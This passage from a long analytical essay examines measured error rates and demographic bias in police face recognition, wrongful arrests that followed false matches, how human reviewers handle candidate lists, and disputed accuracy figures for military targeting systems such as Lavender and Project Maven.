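The laboratory had found a similar pattern in software from NEC, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. For *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), volunteers walked past live cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022, and the laboratory later ran the video against 178,000 custody photographs. It found no significant difference between groups in false positives at thresholds of 0.60 and above, but did find one at lower thresholds. At 0.56 the software falsely matched 33 volunteers, 22 of them Black, although Black people made up only 27% of the volunteers. Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible.

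The Home Office chose an IDEMIA algorithm to replace Cognitec on the national database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and a nearly identical gallery. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group.

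IDEMIA also did better than Cognitec when the laboratory set the threshold low enough to produce errors. At an overall false positive rate of 2%, IDEMIA's rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. Cognitec's rates were 9.9% and 0.1% at an overall rate of 2.7%, so the improvement isn't just the result of a stricter threshold. Cognitec's software has improved too. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points to clear gains in NIST's tests of later versions.

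The third comparison covers a live scanning system from Corsight. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) ran the London and Cardiff video against a watchlist of 180,000 photographs. Differences between groups were not statistically significant at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used. At 50 they were significant, with a false positive rate of 2.67% for Black women and zero for white people. The laboratory judged the system "not equitable" at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, a summary by Science & Technology in Policing, says that the laboratory considered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50, but gives results only for 63 and 55.

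### What does "no statistically significant" bias mean?

A Home Office spokesperson said that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The laboratory called a difference between groups significant if one at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the groups had the same true error rate. A difference that isn't significant could be due to chance, or it could be real but too hard to detect with so few errors.

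At a threshold of 55, Corsight's system produced seven false alerts, which involved only three of the 401 volunteers: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The woman seems to have set off five of the seven, since her group's average implies a false alert on half of her ten walks past the cameras. If three volunteers were picked at random, at least two would be Black about 19% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for or against bias. The National Physical Laboratory says there were too few alerts to reveal a difference.

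A stricter threshold can make a disparity statistically insignificant either by shrinking it or by leaving too few errors for a test to detect it. In both cases, fewer people are wrongly matched, which is still a benefit.

Whether the errors appear biased also depends on which groups are compared. At NEC's threshold of 0.60, with the adjusted settings for detecting faces, the software falsely matched seven people, four Asian and three Black. Mansfield found no significant imbalance. But if false matches were equally likely for every volunteer, the chance that none of the seven would be white is only about 2%. This doesn't prove bias, because the comparison between white volunteers and everyone else was made after the results were known, and anyone who tries enough comparisons will eventually find a large difference by chance.

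IDEMIA's perfect score does not prove that its software makes no errors. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so by the 3/*n* rule, up to 5% of Black women could have a face that the software would confuse with someone in the test gallery. The national database is about 100 times larger than that gallery. The volunteers also posed for all their photographs within a day or two, so the test did not measure the effects of ageing. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the IDEMIA results makes a more cautious claim than the spokesperson did, stating that there are settings with no significant demographic variation and that the Home Office will monitor the service in use.

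A statistically significant difference can be small. When IDEMIA's system was set to miss 1% of people overall, it missed 0.2% of the oldest volunteers and 1.7% of the youngest. The laboratory found a statistically significant difference between the oldest group and the rest, but that difference would matter much less to most people than Cognitec's false positives.

A better approach is to set a maximum acceptable error rate beforehand, then check whether every group is below it. The Corsight test partly does this. It cites police guidance that false alerts should usually affect fewer than one in 1,000 (0.1%) of the people who pass the cameras and are not on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 55, the estimate for Black women is 0.083%, just inside that limit. But the standard error is as large as the estimate, so the true rate could easily be above the limit. The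 laboratory still classed the system as equitable at that setting, because the difference between groups was not statistically significant.

### Developments in 2026

The Home Office planned to test IDEMIA's algorithm in real police work in early 2026. Meanwhile, concern about bias had spread to live scanning. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) disclosed in March that Essex Police had paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the forces accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO also told police to check their systems' accuracy and reduce the risk of bias.

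On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced new laws on police face recognition and an independent watchdog for it. A week later the police inspectorate published the inspection that the Home Office had requested after the Cognitec results. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that police had not yet replaced Cognitec at the time of the inspection.

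The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human review that the Home Office relied on. Some investigators acted on a potential match without looking for enough other evidence. Some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces, whereas the laboratory's photographers had retaken any blurred picture.

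## What do wrongful arrests show about errors that algorithm tests leave out?

Tests of face recognition software leave out the reviewer, the investigator and the judge who approves an arrest. Hardly anyone has measured how often the whole procedure leads police to an innocent person. Wrongful arrests aren't enough to calculate that rate, but lawsuits and news reports about them show where people missed the software's mistake.

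### Robert Williams in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. They had run a face recognition search on a poor-quality still from the shop's security video. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that the search returned 243 photographs, and that an old driving licence picture of Williams ranked ninth. The person who ran the search thought he was the best match and sent his name to a detective.

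The detective showed six photographs to a security contractor, who chose Williams. The police treated this as a witness identification and obtained a warrant. But the contractor had seen only the video, not the thief, and so was repeating the comparison that the software and its operator had already made. Before the arrest, nobody asked Williams where he had been during the theft.

He spent about 30 hours in custody, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a later Florida case. Detroit now forbids arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup.

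### Angela Lipps in Tennessee and North Dakota

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had surveillance images of a bank fraud suspect. A neighbouring police department's Clearview AI software linked the images to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. According to Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months*, a detective compared the result with her driving licence and social media pictures. The detective seems to have taken the resemblance as confirmation, but someone who resembles the suspect in one photograph will probably resemble them in others too.

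Bank records later showed that Lipps was in Tennessee during the frauds. Her lawyers said officers knew where she lived but had apparently not investigated whether she had travelled to North Dakota, according to a statement quoted in KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). Detectives also at first failed to send the images to the state's intelligence centre. When they did, analysts there identified other possible suspects, according to Particle.news' *Fargo Police Tighten Facial Recognition Use After Wrongful Jailing From AI Match*.

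The Tennessee woman was in custody for 163 days. Sottile, in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, dates her arrest to 14 July 2025, and The Jerusalem Post reports that she was released on 24 December. News reports variously give the length of her detention as 108 days, more than five months or nearly six months. The 108 days cover only her time in the Tennessee jail, before her transfer to North Dakota at the end of October. Police did not interview her properly until 19 December, five days before her release.

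Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards. According to Particle.news' *Fargo Police Defend AI-Linked Probe After Woman's Wrongful Jailing*, they said there was probable cause for the warrant, a prosecutor had reviewed the case, and detectives had not relied on the software alone. The police also said nobody had told them until 5 December that Lipps was in custody. In March 2026 the police chief, Dave Zibolski, acknowledged errors and barred officers from using the neighbouring department's system. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) described this as an apology, though Sottile reported that the police had stopped short of apologising directly.

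The poor communication explains part of the delay, but it does not explain why the warrant was issued. Zibolski's defence also shows how several officials can approve an arrest without anyone checking the identification. A prosecutor or judge who reads only the detective's account can approve the arrest without any further evidence of who committed the crime.

### The "93% match" in Jacksonville

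In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, with him. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. The account below comes mainly from Dillon's lawsuit, so it is one side's version.

According to the complaint, an officer photographed a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage, and police apparently used those pictures for the search. The man's face was small, turned and partly in shadow. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and reported that the man was "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The sergeant allegedly did not say how many other candidates the software had returned, what their scores were, or how poor the picture was.

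The investigating officer seems to have taken the score to mean a near-certain match. In a phone call that day, Dillon recalls, the officer said he was convinced that Dillon was the man in the video. The warrant application repeated the 93% figure, which, like any similarity score, was not the probability that the pictures showed the same person.

Florida's shared police system, FACES, held 38.5 million images in 2022, and a gallery that large is likely to contain lookalikes. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the sheriff's office uses FACES, but the complaint does not identify the system that produced Dillon's score.

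The restaurant manager had told police that the man in the footage was a regular customer, which should have cast serious doubt on Dillon as a suspect, since he lived 300 miles away and said he had never visited the town. Dillon also told the officer that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to the ACLU, police did not check the footage for the scar, look for the man in older recordings, or ask McDonald's who had placed the man's order, which was apparently made online.

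Police did run one useful check, a search of automatic number plate reader records, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the days around the incident. The officer left this result out of the warrant application, along with Dillon's denial and the manager's remark about a regular customer. The result alone would not have cleared Dillon, because he could have travelled in another car. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest.

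The sheriff's office made a similar mistake with Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. A man had bought a stolen car in Jacksonville in April 2025, and police searched for the seller using surveillance video and a fake Georgia identity card. The software returned Richardson as an "85% match". The buyer and his brother each picked him from a lineup. Timecards showed that he had been at work nearly 400 miles away. By then he had spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and about 50 in Jacksonville, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. He lost his job and his home.

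The sheriff's office said people were wrong to assume that face recognition had been the deciding factor, since two witnesses had each spent about 30 minutes with the seller. Its statement, printed in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, calls the similarity score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". Readers can easily misunderstand this wording in the same way as "93% match".

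In September 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported a third Jacksonville case. A deputy had arrested a 38-year-old father, identified only as Nick, for soliciting a child online. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) says the deputy relied on face recognition instead of investigating fully, but did not act dishonestly. Prosecutors left her off their list of officers with doubtful credibility because it generally covers dishonesty, not mistakes.

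### Why the witness may repeat the software's mistake

The software had chosen Richardson because he looked like the seller. This makes the two witnesses against him weaker as independent evidence than they seem, even though both had met the seller face to face and they viewed the lineups separately. If a search returns the wrong person, that person will probably resemble the offender closely enough to mislead a witness too.

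The usual design of a lineup makes this worse. Police put the suspect's photograph among "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent who should look like the suspect. When the suspect is a lookalike found by a face search, the fillers are chosen to resemble the lookalike rather than the offender, so the suspect is likely to be the person in the lineup who looks most like the offender. The manager in Dillon's case wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The ACLU says that witnesses picked the wrong person from a lineup in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it knew of by July 2026.

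A likelihood ratio shows how much weaker a lineup identification is as evidence when a face search supplied the suspect. Suppose a witness picks the real offender 60% of the time, and picks an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police found that suspect through a false tip. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6. If the probability of guilt was 50% before the lineup, the witness's choice raises it to 86%. Suppose instead that a face search supplied the innocent suspect, and witnesses pick such lookalikes 50% of the time. The ratio is then 60/50, or 1.2, and the probability rises only to 55%. These percentages are invented, but the ratio must fall whenever resemblance makes witnesses more likely to pick an innocent suspect.

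A second witness does not solve the problem, because two witnesses would both be wrong about the lookalike at least 25% of the time if a face that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other. Two independent witnesses would both be wrong about the ordinary suspect 1% of the time.

The same resemblance affects every step that relies on the face, which is why the Center on Privacy & Technology warns that the software and the people using it may compound each other's mistakes. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for offenders who are not in the gallery, and reviewers forward an innocent person's name in 300 of them. If witnesses pick half of those people, and police overlook the alibis of one in five of those picked, 30 innocent people are arrested. Someone who used the 10% figure for ordinary lineups instead of half would predict only six.

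A face search selects people for their resemblance to the person in the image, so independent confirmation of a match has to come from other evidence. Phone location, payment records, fingerprints at the scene or a timecard can all show that a match is wrong, however close the resemblance.

### How well do people review candidate lists?

In a 2015 experiment, White and colleagues gave people lists of eight faces that software had selected from a passport database. Passport staff who used such software at work were wrong about half the time, no better than students. Specialist facial examiners were right more often, by about 20 percentage points. These figures combine different mistakes, including overlooking the right person and choosing a stranger, so they are not false positive rates. The experiment also used passport photographs, which are usually much clearer than surveillance stills.

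Experience alone doesn't make someone a good reviewer. In evidence to Parliament, White and colleagues said that the ability to recognise faces varies greatly between people and is largely inherited. They recommended testing candidates for that ability when choosing reviewers, because training helps less. Commercial courses are often ineffective, even when trainees praise them.

People and software can still do better together than separately. The best-known evidence is a 2018 experiment by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, in which people rated how likely each of 20 pairs of photographs was to show the same person. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair would receive a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The median score was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for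 facial examiners, and the best algorithm scored 0.96. When the researchers averaged each examiner's ratings with that algorithm's, the median score was 1.

Police cannot assume the same benefit, because the examiners in that experiment gave their ratings without seeing the algorithm's. In 2023, Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock tested the more usual arrangement by showing volunteers a simulated system's decision on each pair of faces before asking for theirs. The volunteers became more accurate but remained less accurate than the system would have been alone. They failed to correct many of its errors and overruled many of its correct decisions.

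John Howard and colleagues had found one reason in 2020. They asked 376 volunteers to rate pairs of faces, some of which carried a label saying that an earlier decision had judged the pair a match or not a match. The labels shifted all the ratings in their direction by about one step on the scale, but did not make people worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. It made no difference whether the volunteers thought the decision came from a person or a computer.

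A candidate's position on the list can also influence reviewers. In 2012 Itiel Dror and colleagues inserted altered candidate lists into the normal work of 23 fingerprint examiners. False identifications were more common near the top of a list, even when the correct print appeared further down. To reduce this influence, reviewers could see the candidates in random order, without scores, and record a judgement on each before learning how the software ranked them. The police could then combine the reviewers' judgements with the software's results, as Phillips and colleagues did, without letting one influence the other.

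A human reviewer may not catch the software's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that algorithms are often more accurate than people and tend to fail on difficult cases, where people may fail too. In Dillon's case, the useful information was his address, because a careful reviewer might have been unable to tell the men apart by comparing his photograph with the dark, blurred probe image.

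### Is a match only a lead?

Police and suppliers usually respond to these cases by saying that a search result is only a lead, and that officers who treat it as more are misusing it. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if anyone offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. This is a reasonable defence of the software. Detectives follow unreliable leads all the time, including anonymous tips, and even if most tips are wrong, checking them can solve a case.

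The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests from face searches in the first five years they used the technology, and that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. The number of arrests doesn't show how many were correct, or how many suspects police would have found anyway. Still, it's unlikely that most of these leads were worthless, and a ban would leave some serious crimes unsolved.

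This defence is weak because the rule often has little effect in practice. Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy that results were "strictly investigative leads". According to the complaint, the policy did not explain what further evidence officers needed, so an officer could follow it by arranging a lineup. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found officers arresting suspects suggested by the software without investigating independently. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, campaigns against police use of the technology, but the cases in Fargo and Jacksonville match the *Post*'s findings.

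Database searches also create a risk, absent from most other leads, that police will suspect someone with no connection to the place or the victim. People whom witnesses misidentified before police had software usually had some such connection. Dillon, Richardson and Lipps lived hundreds of miles from the crimes and became suspects because their photographs were in a database. The distance should have made the errors easy to catch. A rule requiring police to find evidence placing a candidate near the crime before arranging a lineup would probably have prevented all three arrests, though it would also delay some correct ones.

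### Face searches in immigration enforcement

Immigration officers may use a search result to decide on the spot whether to detain someone. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed in 2025. An officer photographs a person's face, and the app searches government records for a name and immigration status.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of someone's status and had said an officer could ignore a birth certificate that contradicted it. If his account is accurate, ICE does not claim to treat the result as a lead.

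In January 2026, 404 Media reported an official's testimony that the app had given two different names for one detained woman, both wrong. Officers could tell that something was wrong because the names differed. If the app had returned the same wrong name twice, the second result might have looked like confirmation. A single case can't establish an error rate, and no public test seems to measure how often the app is wrong in street conditions or how often officers notice.

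### How many wrongful arrests are there?

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. The ACLU's complaint includes 12 that were public by then, and its total had reached 15 by July. Nick's case became public after that. When the ACLU sued in 2021 over Robert Williams's arrest, supporters of the technology called the arrest an isolated mistake, according to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*.

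These counts are minimums, partly because cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021 at the request of Maryland police, and her case became public in April 2026. Other people may never learn that police used a face search, or may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. Jacksonville police identified Willie Allen Lynch with a poor photograph in 2015, and he was convicted of selling $50 worth of crack cocaine. He says the match was false, but he did not receive the information he needed to challenge it, so his case can't be confidently counted as a correct or a false match.

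Dividing the known wrongful arrests by the number of searches would not give an error rate, because both figures are incomplete. The known cases leave a wide range of error rates possible. If 1% of the 2,878 New York arrests had been mistaken, about 29 innocent people would have been arrested in one city, almost twice as many as the ACLU had found in the whole country. The true share could also be far below 1%.

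Police could learn more about the errors that algorithm tests leave out by keeping better records. For every search, they would need to record the probe image, the software version, the full candidate list with its scores, the reviewer's decision, any other evidence they found before an arrest, and how the case ended. Many agencies have kept much less. When researchers asked about the face-recognition tool FACES in 2016, the sheriff who ran it said his office did not really audit searches for misuse, according to *Wrongful Arrest Exposes Failures in One of the Oldest Police Face-Recognition Tools*.

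An independent team could take a random sample of arrests that followed a search and check each one against evidence unrelated to the person's face. Court outcomes alone would not be enough, because convictions can be wrong and prosecutors sometimes drop charges against guilty people. If all 300 arrests in a sample proved correct, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on the share of wrongful arrests at about 1%. The team would have to report unresolved cases separately.

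Police could also test the earlier steps directly. They could slip pictures of volunteers who are not in the gallery into reviewers' ordinary work and count how often a reviewer passes on someone else's name. This would measure the mistake that started all these cases, and no one would be jailed as a result.

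## How have armed forces measured the errors of AI used to choose targets, and would forensic standards work there?

Armed forces publish almost nothing about the error rates of software that helps them choose targets. Most of the few public numbers come from journalists who interviewed serving or former officers. Outsiders also have much less to examine after a mistaken air strike than they had after the wrongful arrests in Detroit and Jacksonville, which lawsuits and police records eventually exposed.

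### Lavender's 90%

The most detailed error figure appears in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the army used a system called Lavender to select people for air strikes in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then looked for the same features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, suggests features for such a system, including changing phones every few months and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

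About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers act on the selections without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. An officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds confirming that each target was a man.

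The army denies this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it says it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and says analysts must independently verify every target. The statement is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, which +972 also obtained, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that ranked people by their likeness to known militants, with staff choosing the threshold. But the operation he mentioned took place in 2021, and the army may have changed its methods since. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the army's systems.

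If the officers are right, the army at least drew a random sample and counted errors before it relied on the method, which many forensic laboratories had never done. The 90% is a predictive value, the share of marked people who were militants. The false positive rate is the share of non-militants who were marked, so it isn't 10%. If the 90% held for all 37,000 people marked, 3,700 of them were marked wrongly, or about 0.16% of the Gazans who were not militants. Counting only men, because officers rejected women, raises the rate to roughly 0.7%.

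All three percentages describe the same 3,700 people, but the 10% is the relevant figure for an officer about to act on one of the system's selections, as it is with alerts from live cameras. None of the percentages measures how many militants the system missed, because the staff sampled only people it had selected.

The sample also leaves some statistical uncertainty. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 7% to 14%, or between 2,600 and 5,200 of the 37,000 people marked. A larger sample would have narrowed the range, but a forensic reviewer would worry more about how the staff decided who was correctly marked. Nobody knew the true answers, so analysts presumably judged each person from intelligence much like the data the software had used. If they also knew that the system had selected the person, they may have been inclined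 to agree, which would make the 10% figure too low.

### A lower threshold and a wider definition

B. told +972 that on days without enough targets, the army "attacked at a lower threshold". The earlier check doesn't cover the people this added. In this invented example, the staff draw their sample when the threshold is 80:

| Rating | People marked | Correct | Wrong | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
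| 90–100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |
| 80–89 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 1,500 | 85% |
| 70–79 | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60% |

In the check, 90% of the first 20,000 people are correctly marked. Lowering the threshold to 70 raises the total to 37,000 and reduces the share correctly marked to 76%. Of the 17,000 people added, 40% are wrongly marked. An officer who still relied on the 90% figure would assume an error rate of 10% for them, a quarter of the actual rate.

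A change in definition is harder to notice. B. said the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then selected police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose that out of every 100 people marked, 75 are fighters, 15 are police or civil defence workers and 10 have no link to Hamas. The predictive value is 90% under the broad definition and 75% under the narrow one, although the software and the people marked are the same. Another source said the developers had labelled civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" in the training data, so staff who used the same definition would have scored such selections as correct.

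Under the law of war, a person must be more than affiliated with an armed group to be a lawful target. The army's statement describes lawful targets as members of an organised armed group or people who take a direct part in hostilities. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas but usually fits neither description.

A correct label doesn't ensure that the strike hits the right man. According to +972, the army located people partly through their phones, and a man might have given his phone to his son or brother. Sometimes the target had left the house before the strike. Checking that the target was male would not catch these errors. The 90% figure also excludes people who died because they lived with a target. Two of the officers said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, although the army says it assesses every strike individually.

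Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is a reason to doubt the 90% figure, but it doesn't provide a more accurate one.

### Project Maven's 60%

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme for using AI in targeting. Its early work used computer vision software to detect vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Google helped to develop it but withdrew in 2018 after protests about the work. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, now combines video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen.

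The best-known accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which Military Times has since repeated. Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as snow. The drop in snow reflects a distribution shift, like the one blurred pictures cause in face searches.

These numbers seem to describe how often the software recognised an object that was really there. They don't measure how often it reported a tank where there was none, so a program that labelled every vehicle a tank would score 100%. Suppose that ten of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, and that the software finds six of them but also mislabels 1% of the other vehicles as tanks. It then reports about 16 tanks, of which six are real, so its predictive value is 38%. With a false positive rate of 0.01% instead of 1%, the predictive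 value would be 98%. The published figures are consistent with either rate, and they lack a sample size, a confidence interval and a description of the images.

These figures are not current, because the technology has changed greatly since. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven gives even lower figures for the first generation of models, with accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. By the 2026 war with Iran, the Maven Smart System also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) says that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. No error rate for this newer system seems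 to be public.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A 1% misidentification rate would mean that 130 of those targets were the wrong place or person, but the true rate is unknown.

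### Did Maven increase civilian deaths in Somalia?

Without test results, one alternative is to compare what happened before and after an army adopted the software. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, did this for Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, after developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. The analysis compares alleged American strikes in the two years on either side of that date, using figures that Bot Mutiny summarises:

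| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths.

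The remaining difference could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would arise more than a quarter of the time.

At about the same time, in 2017, President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the military let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Accounts differ on whether the military kept a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Intercept (2020) says the rule was reportedly lifted in March 2017, while Informed Comment (2018) quotes the responsible general as saying in April that he would keep it.

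The timing is also evidence against Maven being the main cause of the acceleration. Informed Comment counted 32 strikes in 2017, 30 of them after the start of July. That is at least five a month before Maven arrived. Airwars' figures for the following two years average 6.4 a month. The two sources may count strikes differently, but much of the acceleration seems to have come before Maven.

Airwars compiles the casualty data from military statements, news reports, social media and other public material. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries operate in Somalia and that some strikes attributed to the United States may be another country's. Some of the recorded deaths are also probably based on weak reports. The two periods together have at least 104 deaths, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated a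 minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007 when it counted only better-supported reports.

The main problem is that the Pentagon doesn't disclose which strikes used Maven, so the comparison can't show that using the software led to more civilian deaths. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that it reduced harm, which seems right. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar strikes made with and without the software.

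### A correct detection at Barisha

Maven reportedly did play a part in a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during an American special forces raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi, relying on Manson's book, writes that the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

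If Barakat is telling the truth, this was a fatal misidentification, yet a test of the software would count it as a success because the program was meant to find vehicles and it found one. The mistake was treating the vehicle as hostile. Better detection could even have made things worse, because the men would probably have driven past if nobody had noticed them.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) reports that at least 157 people died, most of them children. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November, according to O'Connor, so most of what the public knows comes from leaks.

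In all the leaked accounts, old data played a large part. Just Security reports that a preliminary American inquiry found US forces were probably responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the building as a military target because it once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that the building was fenced off, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site years before the strike, but the note went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

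Accounts of AI's role in the Iranian school strike differ. Former officials told Semafor that the base was a fixed target of the kind planners choose in advance, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated imagery and staff cuts (summarised in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes (2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). David Petraeus, a retired general, thinks a human made the final decision.

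These accounts could all be true. Software may have recommended a site from a record that people had failed to update, and an officer may have approved it without checking it again. It remains unknown whether planners would have struck the building without the recommendation.

A UN fact-finding mission examined responsibility for the strike rather than the software. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission rejected the theory that a missile aimed at the base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the United States had targeted the building itself. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

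Minab also shows how a test of targeting software could go wrong. If testers took the "true" status of each building from the same intelligence database that the software uses, selecting the school would count as a correct answer. The test would measure agreement with the database, and outdated records would make the software look more accurate than it is.

### What the law requires of an identification

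The law of war has rules about uncertainty, though it has no *Daubert* hearing. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, attackers must treat them as one. The treaty has a similar rule for places that normally serve civilians, such as schools.

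The United States and Israel never ratified this treaty, though both accept a duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military targets.

The duty to verify resembles validity as applied because it concerns the particular person or building, so a low average error rate doesn't fulfill it. If an officer could have checked the Minab site against recent images in a few minutes, the software's accuracy elsewhere is irrelevant to whether the duty was met. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues on similar grounds that using outdated intelligence there was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

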